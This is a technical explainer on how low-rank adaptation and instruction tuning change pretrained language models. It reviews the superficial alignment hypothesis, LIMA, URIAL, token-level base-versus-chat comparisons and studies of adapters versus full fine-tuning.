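# What low-rank adaptation changes in a pretrained language model during instruction tuning

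## Instruction tuning, low-rank adapters and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a large language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which predicts text. A second, much shorter stage of training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. This stage usually includes instruction tuning, which is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses.

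Instruction tuning can update all the model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or it can freeze them and train a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, is one of the most widely used methods of the second kind.

Researchers disagree about how deeply instruction tuning changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches only the format and style of its answers. If the hypothesis is correct, a hospital that tunes a model on medical questions and answers will get a model that sounds more like a doctor but has no more medical knowledge than before.

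### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and an answer is only one plausible continuation of a question. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives examples from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. The researchers showed it a short Python function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from a quiz. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. The tuned model, InstructGPT, answered the code question (not quite correctly) and began the story.

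The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so instruction tuning does not account for the whole contrast. They also report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the base model could evidently produce an answer, but not reliably.

Instruction tuning makes that kind of continuation the likely one. A typical training pair comes from the LIMA dataset, described below. The instruction asks for an email inviting friends to a new book club. The response opens with "Here is an example email invitation for a book club", then gives a subject line, a greeting, a few friendly sentences and a placeholder for the date. Call the instruction x and the tokens of the response y₁ to yₙ. Training lowers the loss

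L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) uses this objective for both full fine-tuning and adapters. The sum covers only the response, so the model receives the instruction as context but is not penalized for failing to predict it.

This formula is the same for stylistic and factual tokens, but less probable tokens add more to the loss. A token to which the base model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the base model would predict most of a good answer correctly once the answer is under way, most of the loss comes from the few tokens it would not have predicted, such as the opening words. This is a reason to expect mostly stylistic changes, but it doesn't guarantee them, because a response containing a fact the base model lacks also has improbable tokens, and these affect training just as strongly.

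### The adapter

A transformer, the network design behind these models, consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into the output Wx. Training changes W to W + ΔW. Under full fine-tuning, ΔW can be any d by k matrix. Hu and colleagues instead write the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts only A and B, which together form the adapter. The constant α scales the update, and dividing by r keeps that scale roughly steady when the rank changes. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, dividing by r also makes the best learning rate (the size of each training step) nearly independent of rank.

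With d and k both 4,096 and a rank of 8, A first maps the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B then maps those eight to 4,096 outputs. The adapter can therefore add only a linear combination of the eight columns of B. If x has no component along the eight rows of A, the adapter adds nothing, and the layer's output for x is the same as before tuning.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero, W′ equals W, and the tuned model begins identical to the base model. If A and B both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the chain rule gives a gradient of (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. With A random, the first step changes only B. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, that step changes the weight matrix by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA, whereas full fine-tuning would change it by −ηG. The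 adapter's first step is thus the full fine-tuning step passed through the eight random directions in A and rescaled. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an adapter as a gradient compressor.

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. The adapter has r(d + k) = 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. These sizes are ordinary. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank and gives the same width as its example. The share can be much lower across a whole model, since many users attach adapters to only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a user can add the product of the adapter's two factors to W and discard the factors, so the tuned model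 runs as fast as the original.

### Why a low rank might be enough

The argument for restricting the update in this way came from earlier work on how few numbers tuning needs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) froze a pretrained model and trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the weights. They looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, roughly 200 numbers were enough on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The required length fell as pretraining went on and tended to be shorter for larger models.

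Hu and colleagues conjectured from this that the change to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". The earlier result does not prove this, since 200 numbers spread at random over a network can still produce a full-rank change in every matrix. They tested the idea on GPT-3 with adapters on two types of attention matrix. Rank 1 scored 73.4% at translating questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.3% and 91.4%.

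Those are narrow tasks with short outputs, unlike open-ended conversation. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task. For a task in a language absent from pretraining, they wrote, retraining the entire model could certainly do better. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that full fine-tuning produces updates with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Low rank is therefore a restriction that LoRA imposes, although some tasks can still be learned well under it.

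A low-rank update can be large, and even a small one need not be superficial. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix acts, so multiplying a rank-one matrix by a million leaves its rank at one. Hu and colleagues compared updates to one attention matrix of GPT-3, which had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 61.95. The rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91, about 11% of the original matrix's norm and almost twice the rank-64 update's 3.57. Within the directions where the rank-4 update acted, the original matrix had a norm of just 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as large there. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that adapters amplify features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised. Their interpretation is similar in spirit to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was named two years later.

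A low-rank update can also encode factual content. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a single matrix of GPT-2 XL by a rank-one update, calculated so that the model's internal signal for a chosen subject would retrieve a new attribute. One such edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In a test on 10,000 factual statements, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, against 22.2% before editing. Low rank therefore would not prevent instruction tuning from writing facts into an adapter, but the result does not show that it would do so, because Meng and colleagues computed these updates directly, one fact at a time.

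The evidence on skills is less clear. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI with six worked examples in its prompt, not far above the one in three expected from guessing, and 91.7% with an adapter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Thirteen numbers can hold very little information, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Even so, the change in what the model could reliably do went well beyond tone.

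### LIMA and the hypothesis

The idea that tuning exposes existing abilities predates tests of it with small datasets. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, citing as evidence that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The supervised part took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

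Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They write that a model acquires nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in pretraining, and that alignment only shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversations with people. They inferred that if tuning mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough.

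To test the corollary, the researchers assembled 1,000 training pairs, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied instructions but uniform responses, so they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length that weren't in the first person, and in their own answers they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

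They then tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion weights, on this set to produce LIMA, and compared it with five other assistants on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. LIMA's response won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, all as of April 2023. LIMA also did better than a LLaMa model of the same size tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. In separate experiments with a 7-billion-weight model, using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, but filtering the data for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

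LIMA was fine-tuned without LoRA. Zhou and colleagues do not use the phrase "full fine-tuning", but they describe a standard fine-tuning recipe, with 15 passes over the data at an initial learning rate of 0.00001, and mention neither frozen weights nor an adapter. The hypothesis therefore began as a claim about tuning in general, and the original experiment left all 65 billion weights free to change.

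In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) concluded that adapters learn only how to begin a response and what style to use, while full fine-tuning changes the model more deeply and damages its knowledge. If they are right, the superficial alignment hypothesis fits LoRA best and fits full fine-tuning, the method used to train LIMA, rather badly.

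LIMA's results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than for its corollary. They show that 1,000 good examples can produce an assistant whose answers people like. But the five comparison models did not include the untuned LLaMa, and no test measured what the model knew before and after tuning. Raters chose the response they preferred, which does not establish whether its claims were correct. The small dataset does not imply a small change to the model either, since 15 passes over 1,000 examples can change the weights substantially.

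Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no agreed definitions. Supporters of the hypothesis have cited how few examples tuning needs, how few weights it has to change, and how well careful prompting works with no training at all. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with further tuning, which should not happen if the ability was there from the start. To compare these arguments using a common measure, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the hypothesis formally in terms of the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to a task.

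### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one.

Token distribution shift is the difference between the base model's and the tuned model's next-token probabilities, given the same preceding text. It takes little compute to measure and covers every position in a response, but it doesn't show whether a changed token matters. For example, replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" changes one token and can make a true sentence false, while rewriting a paragraph in a warmer tone changes dozens of tokens and can leave every claim intact.

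To measure whether instruction tuning makes a model's answers more or less factual, a human or automatic judge has to check their claims. The result can change even when the knowledge stored in the model doesn't. A model that has learned to give long, detailed answers makes more claims per answer, and some of the extra claims will be wrong.

**Does the model learn new facts or skills?** Testing this requires a fact or skill that the training data contains and that no prompt could elicit from the base model. Token comparisons can miss such learning. If tuning raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, a model that always outputs its most probable token will give the same wrong answer as before.

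Ghosh and colleagues take a small token shift as a sign that a response rests on pretrained knowledge and a large shift as a sign of newly acquired knowledge. When the heavily shifted models score worse on factuality, the researchers conclude that the new knowledge does harm. Each inference is plausible but needs its own evidence. The last is even harder to check because they use "knowledge" for both factual information and the skill to carry out tasks. They limit their conclusions to instruction tuning and warn that training meant to add knowledge or abilities may require a different kind of data.

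## Comparing a base model with its chat version token by token

LIMA supported the superficial alignment hypothesis only indirectly. Later the same year, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly examined what tuning changes. They took answers written by a chat model and checked, at every token, what the base model would have predicted. Several later studies reuse this method, including one by Ghosh and colleagues that applied it to adapters.

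### How the comparison works

The chat model first answers a question by greedy decoding, always outputting its most probable token. For each position in the answer, Lin and colleagues then give the base model the same question and the chat model's answer up to that position, and record the probability the base model assigns to every possible next token.

Three measures describe the difference at each position. The base rank is the place of the chat model's token in the base model's list, ordered by probability. A token with base rank 1 is unshifted, one with rank 2 or 3 is marginal, and one with a higher rank is shifted. The base probability is the probability that the base model gives to the same token. The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two whole distributions:

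KL(tuned || base) = Σ p_tuned(v) × ln(p_tuned(v) / p_base(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when the base model gives little probability to tokens that the tuned model favors. Take an invented vocabulary of four tokens, at the first position of an answer:

| Token | Tuned model | Base model | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
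| Thank | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.10) = 1.362 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.139 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) = −0.090 |
| It | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.069 |

The tuned model generates "Thank". The base model gives this token a probability of 0.1, lower than all three alternatives, so its base rank is 4 and it is shifted. The KL divergence is about 1.06 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two models in the formula would give about 0.90, so KL figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same direction.

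KL divergence and base rank can disagree. Suppose the tuned model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and two others 0.005 each, while the base model gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The KL divergence is about 1.02, almost as large as before, but the first token counts as unshifted because its base rank is 1. Sampling from the base model would still produce a different token about two times in three.

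Lin and colleagues give an example from an answer about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model ranked "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%, which makes "artists" a marginal token. The choice made little difference to the answer, since the chat model went on to write "artists and writers".

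### Which tokens shift

Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2-7B's chat version were unshifted (the base model's first choice), 14.5% were marginal (its second or third choice), and 7.8% were shifted (outside its top three). At these rates, the two models' first choices would differ at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer, and about 16 of those tokens would be shifted.

Llama-2's chat version was trained with reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning, so Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct, two chat models tuned only by supervised training. They report that 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs, but they give 5 to 8% in their conclusion, which fits the 7.8% figure better. The pattern evidently does not depend on reinforcement learning.

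The tokens that shifted most often were openings such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Great", words that introduce a list, such as "Here" and "including", and words of caution or refusal, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The fragment "Rem" also shifted often, because chat models often end with a paragraph that starts with "Remember". Words that carried information mostly did not shift. In an answer about dogs, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, as well as most of the words giving the breed's weight and length. A fifth of the prompts were harmful requests, so refusal words probably make up a larger share of the list than they would in ordinary use.

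The shift between the two models' predictions gets smaller as the answer goes on. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the base rank falls below 5 after roughly the first five tokens, the KL divergence keeps falling, and the probability the base model assigns to the chat model's token approaches 1 near the end. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning matters most for the first tokens, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

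Part of the measured shift may come from the prompts instead of the weights. The base model received each question in a plain layout with one heading for the query and one for the answer. Llama-2's chat version received its official template, with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to give helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. With the same instructions, the base model might well have ranked "However" or "sorry" higher, which would mean that training changed the model even less than the count suggests.

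### URIAL, or getting the same behavior from a prompt

If a base model predicts most of a chat model's answer once the answer is under way, the right prompt might be enough to get it started. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing any weights, using URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token text placed before every question. It contains a system prompt and three sample questions with answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession legally, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer to the last one is a refusal. The answers open with a greeting, list their points where that makes sense, and end with a friendly or cautionary note.

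GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored answers to the 200 harmful requests for safety.

| Model | Average of six scores | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain template | 2.90 | 3.14 |
| Llama-2-7B with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.16 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 4.47 | 4.26 |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL | 4.63 | 4.50 |
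| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.44 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-70B, plain template | 3.33 | 3.78 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 4.67 | 4.54 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher than their chat versions. Human annotators compared answers to 100 prompts and called most pairs a tie, but when they had a preference, they usually chose URIAL (20.0% against 8.9% for Mistral).

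This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the token counts, because here the base model generates the whole answer. The sample answers contain almost none of the facts needed to answer the test questions, so those facts must come from pretraining. The same Llama-2-7B weights scored 3.14 for factuality with one prompt and 4.16 with another. Judged factuality can therefore change by a full point without any change in the knowledge stored in the model, which matters when interpreting other studies.

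URIAL cannot establish that tuning leaves a model's knowledge intact, and one of Lin and colleagues' own cases suggests that it doesn't. Asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it became Meta Platforms in October 2021. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not changed its name. Lin and colleagues interpret this as forgetting caused by tuning, which fits poorly with their claim that tuning is superficial. A single question can't settle whether tuning removes knowledge, and the tuned model may still hold the fact but fail to retrieve it.

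URIAL's success was also narrower than the first results suggested. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more models with MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and is scored out of 10. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on the first question and 5.09 on the follow-up, while its official chat version scored 8.96 and 8.51. Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B were the only models that beat their official chat versions on the first question when used with URIAL, and Lin and colleagues had used both.

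Some of the follow-up gap comes from the prompt, which contains only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the chat version's 7.73. The official chat versions were also trained on far more than three examples, often with reinforcement learning as well. A fairer test used the same high-quality examples either as a prompt or as training data. The two methods did about equally well on the first question, but training did clearly better on the follow-up.

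Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding settings explain much of URIAL's performance. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, as in URIAL's code, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. This suggests that URIAL's examples contribute less than they seemed to, but it supports the hypothesis, because it means that the base model could already follow many instructions under these decoding settings.

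### What a small count can hide

Few shifted tokens do not by themselves show that the model's knowledge is unchanged, because the base model predicts each token from a prefix that the tuned model wrote. The wrong answer about Facebook was "No, Facebook corporation did not change its name. It is still called Facebook, Inc." Nearly everything after "No" follows from that word. If the base model ranked "No" fourth and agreed with the remaining 19 or so tokens, 95% of the answer would count as unshifted, even though the base model would have said the opposite on its own. An early token can also determine whether the model answers at all or writes more quiz questions, as GPT-3 did. We should therefore expect the shift to fade along the answer whether the early tokens are trivial or decisive.

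Experiments that insert tokens show that a few of them can matter a lot. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a large base model write text, with a small chat model supplying the next word whenever the base model's top token had a probability below 0.3 or 0.4. They chose this rule because base models are unsure where chat models differ from them. In one comparison, a cutoff of 0.5 caught over 80% of these shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

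In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. Llama-2-70B alone answered that 21 were not called back. When a small chat model inserted words such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", Llama-2-70B worked through the problem in steps and correctly answered 17. Across 11 benchmarks, inserting about a tenth of the tokens this way raised Gemma-2-27B's average score from 12.4% to 70.3%, close to the 74.4% of its own chat version. The small chat model scored 55.7% alone, so it may have supplied some of the content as well as the style. That does not explain the result on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, where the base model scored 6.7%, the small model 4.7%, and the two together 86.0%.

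*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that single words from an 8-billion-weight chat model were enough to reduce a 70-billion-weight base model's varied output to the narrow range typical of chat models. The words were inserted where the base model gave no next word a high probability.

The base model clearly had the ability, but the extra words would still matter to a user because they raise the share of correct answers from 12% to 70%.

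The effect can depend on tokens that Lin and colleagues would classify as little changed. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They let the base model write but took the token from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed strongly. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, about 38 such tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, substituting 29 tokens from the base model was enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%. The substituted tokens mostly looked like reasonable alternatives. Where the distributions differed strongly, over 90% of the trained model's first choices were already among the base model's top three, so they would count as unshifted or marginal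 under Lin and colleagues' categories.

Stylistic and factual tokens are also not fully separate, because restricting a chat model's wording can change the content of its answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to answer questions under trivial restrictions, such as using no commas or avoiding the word "the". The restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Banning an opener such as "Certainly!" cut the rated thoroughness of the most fragile model's answers by 40%. Base models under the same restrictions showed no consistent loss.

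The chat models still had the knowledge behind the missing claims. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the", they kept 59 to 96% of its length. Tuning seems to have made planning a full answer depend on a particular way of writing it. The researchers could predict an answer's length from the chat models' internal activations before the first token, but not from those of the base models. Comparing next-token probabilities would not directly reveal this kind of change.

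Training meant to add knowledge can also shift few tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) describes a method for further pretraining on medical text. In a comparison on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the method shifted only 2.18% of tokens, fewer than Lin and colleagues found for chat tuning. *ADEPT* treats this low figure as a sign that the method adds medical knowledge efficiently, while Lin and colleagues took a small shift as evidence that the model had learned no facts. A small shift alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned new facts.

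A more useful comparison separates tokens in supported claims from tokens in unsupported ones. *Features as Rewards* (2026) did this for a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, and found an average KL divergence of 0.0127 on supported claims and 0.0166 on unsupported ones. The difference is smaller than the spread reported for either figure, so it only weakly suggests that training had a stronger effect on unsupported claims.

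### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, are a harder case for the method. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with several smaller models. They counted a mismatch wherever the smaller model's top-ranked token differed from the token the large model wrote.

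The mismatch rate between an ordinary chat model and a base model fell as the answer went on and stayed low, as Lin and colleagues had found. The rate between the reasoning model and a small base or chat model fell to about 0.2, then climbed back to about 0.3 and stayed there. The mismatches clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and dropped steeply within a few tokens. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following, because a longer prefix does not remove the difference.

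The smaller models had only 1.5 billion weights, so size could explain the mismatch. Li and colleagues' data partly answer this objection, because a reasoning model of the same small size, trained on similar data, agreed closely with the large one from the beginning. But they did not compare the 32-billion-weight model with its own base, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning training changed that model. Li and colleagues describe the words that differ as mostly stylistic. Their case depends on how persistently those words recur, and perhaps on what the words do, since "wait" often starts a check of the previous step.

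The same data suggest that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of shared knowledge. A base model with 1.5 billion weights agreed with a reasoning model about 20 times its size on about 70% of tokens (a mismatch rate of 0.3). This is not far below the 77.7% for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, although the tasks differ. Much of any text is predictable from grammar and the words just before it, so two models can agree on those parts even if their knowledge differs.

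Two later comparisons measured how much models learned as well as how many tokens shifted. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, once by supervised training on worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. Supervised training left 78.9% of tokens unshifted and shifted 5.5%, much like chat tuning, while reinforcement learning left 95.1% unshifted and shifted 0.2%. Yet reinforcement learning improved test scores more. On the researchers' own test, Qwen3-8B scored 41.2% before training, 44.5% after supervised training and 52.2% after reinforcement learning, and the scores of two other models ranked in the same order. Many of the words that shifted under supervised training, such as "requested" and "allowed", came from the phrasing of the training problems.

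Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Supervised training on long worked solutions raised its AIME 2024 score from 13.0% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7%. Supervised training produced a much larger KL divergence than reinforcement learning, on both mathematics and unrelated tasks, and shifted many words unrelated to the problems. It also cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left that score at 70.0%. In this experiment, the size of the shift reflected the loss of other abilities better than the gain in mathematics.

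## The same comparison for adapters and full fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues studied chat models that different developers had trained on different data, so their results can't show whether the training method affects the size of the shift. Ghosh and colleagues tuned models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then ran the same token comparison on each. LoRA shifted the predictions much less than full fine-tuning did, and mostly at the start of sentences.

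### The experiment

There were five base models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, Mistral-7B, and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model with 1.3 billion. The largest took part in only some of the tests because of the cost. The instruction datasets differed widely in size and origin:

| Dataset | Examples | Origin of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | Online forums, how-to articles and the researchers who built it |
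| Dolly | 15,000 | Employees of the software company Databricks |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | An OpenAI model |
| MedInstruct | 52,000 | A language model, on medical tasks |
| Tulu-V2-Mix | 326,000 | A mixture of existing datasets, including LIMA |

Every training run made three passes over its data, 32 examples at a time, with a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. The adapters had a rank of 8. Ghosh and colleagues also tried ranks of 2, 4, 16 and 32 and saw no substantial change in performance, even though an adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,384 trainable numbers at rank 2 and 262,144 at rank 32.

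Comparing the two methods at the same settings can be unfair, because one learning rate may not suit both. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the best rates differed by more than a factor of ten even among variants of LoRA.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the tuned models on 800 of the 1,000 prompts that Lin and colleagues used, leaving out the harmful requests. Models tuned on medical data answered 216 medical questions instead. Ghosh and colleagues present the token analysis for Llama-2 and give only ratings of the answers for Mistral and Phi.

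### How far the predictions moved

At most positions, the base model would have produced the same token as the LoRA-tuned model. Full fine-tuning caused a much larger shift, whether measured by KL divergence, base probability or base rank. Ghosh and colleagues plot the averages of these measures but don't give the numbers, so the results are hard to compare with the 7.8% of tokens that shifted in Llama-2-7B's official chat version. They report that the chat models trained with human feedback in the earlier study behaved more like the LoRA models in this study than the fully fine-tuned ones.

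Larger models shifted less under both methods. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a larger base model should already be able to produce more of a good answer. But it could also happen if the hypothesis were false, because larger models predict almost any text better. They start with a lower loss on the training responses, so training changes them less.

Each tuned model wrote its own answers, which complicates the comparison between the two methods. If full fine-tuning leads a model to write something odd early on, the base model then has to continue an odd text, and their predictions may keep differing for that reason alone. The shift also usually fades as an answer goes on, so longer answers tend to have a lower average shift. After full fine-tuning on LIMA, Llama-2-7B wrote answers nearly three times as long as after full fine-tuning on Alpaca. Measuring both tuned models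 on one fixed set of answers would separate differences in their predictions from differences in what they wrote.

### What "response initiation" means

To find where the shift occurs, Ghosh and colleagues divided every sentence into its first 5% of tokens and the remaining 95%, and averaged the KL divergence within each part. They did this for models tuned on small and large training sets from Alpaca, Tulu-V2-Mix and MedInstruct. Under LoRA, the divergence was high in the first part and dropped sharply in the second, while the drop was smaller under full fine-tuning.

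The first 5% of a 20-token sentence is one token. In an invented example, a LoRA-tuned model might begin a sentence about sleep with "However" where the base model would begin with "Most". Once the first word is chosen, the two models continue the sentence in much the same way.

Ghosh and colleagues call this "response initiation", which is a little misleading because they measured the start of every sentence, not just the start of the answer. At one point they write "sentence or fact initiation", which describes the measurement better. The finding is more important than it sounds, because the first word of a sentence can determine which fact follows. In the example about Facebook's name change, the word "No" was enough to make the rest of the answer false.

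Whether LoRA mainly learns how to start sentences depends on how sharply divergence drops after the first token. If the first token of a 20-token sentence diverges five times as much as each of the others, it accounts for 5/24, or about 21%, of the total divergence. It would have to diverge 19 times as much to account for half.

Some drop would probably appear with any kind of tuning. A sentence can begin in many ways, so the base model spreads its probability over many tokens, and a slight change is enough to reorder them. But in the middle of a set phrase, one token dominates, and a slight change has almost no effect. Li and colleagues found similar clustering with reasoning models, and it had nothing to do with adapters.

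The flatter pattern under full fine-tuning could even come from the same kind of change on a larger scale. Imagine that the base model is choosing between two tokens, and that tuning multiplies the odds of one of them by the same factor everywhere. At the start of a sentence the base model gives that token a probability of 50%, and in the middle only 1%:

| Position | KL divergence if the odds triple | KL divergence if the odds rise a hundredfold |
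|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence (50%) | 0.131 | 0.638 |
| Middle of the sentence (1%) | 0.013 | 1.626 |

The small change produces ten times as much divergence at the start as in the middle, while the large one produces more in the middle because it is strong enough to overturn a prediction to which the base model gave almost all the probability. Real tuning doesn't favor the same token everywhere, but the example shows that the same kind of learning can produce different patterns within sentences. LoRA may simply have changed the model less, possibly because of the shared learning rate.

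### Which words shift

Ghosh and colleagues also looked at the most frequent shifted and marginal tokens in answers from Llama-2-7B. Under LoRA, the shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "typically", or sentence openers, such as "However". "However" was also among the most commonly shifted words in the chat models Lin and colleagues examined. Under full fine-tuning, all kinds of tokens shifted.

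Ghosh and colleagues then searched the training data for whole words rather than tokens, since a token is often only a fragment of a word. About 81.2% of the words that began with a shifted token appeared somewhere in the data, as did 66.7% of those that began with a marginal token. They concluded that full fine-tuning makes a model borrow words from its training examples, and suggested overfitting as a cause.

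These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Most common English words occur somewhere in 52,000 responses, so the same search would also find most of the words in an answer from the base model, which was never trained on those responses. The natural control is the share for unshifted tokens, or for the tokens that shift under LoRA. If that share were also around 80%, the percentages would not be evidence of borrowing. The lower figure for marginal tokens fits what Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but it could also arise because shifted words are more common in general.

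The size of the searched dataset is also unclear. According to the main text, the models in this analysis were tuned on Alpaca, but the caption of the corresponding figure names LIMA, which has about one-fiftieth as many examples. Human experts provided better evidence of borrowing by tracing false phrases to particular training examples.

A shift in content words doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned new content, either. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B with versions fine-tuned on different datasets. The base model tended to give more probability to common words such as "the" and "a", and the tuned versions typically moved some of that probability to more relevant words. Suppose a base model answers a question with "The capital is Paris" and a tuned model answers "Paris". The first token changes from "The" to "Paris",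 even though both answers contain the same fact.

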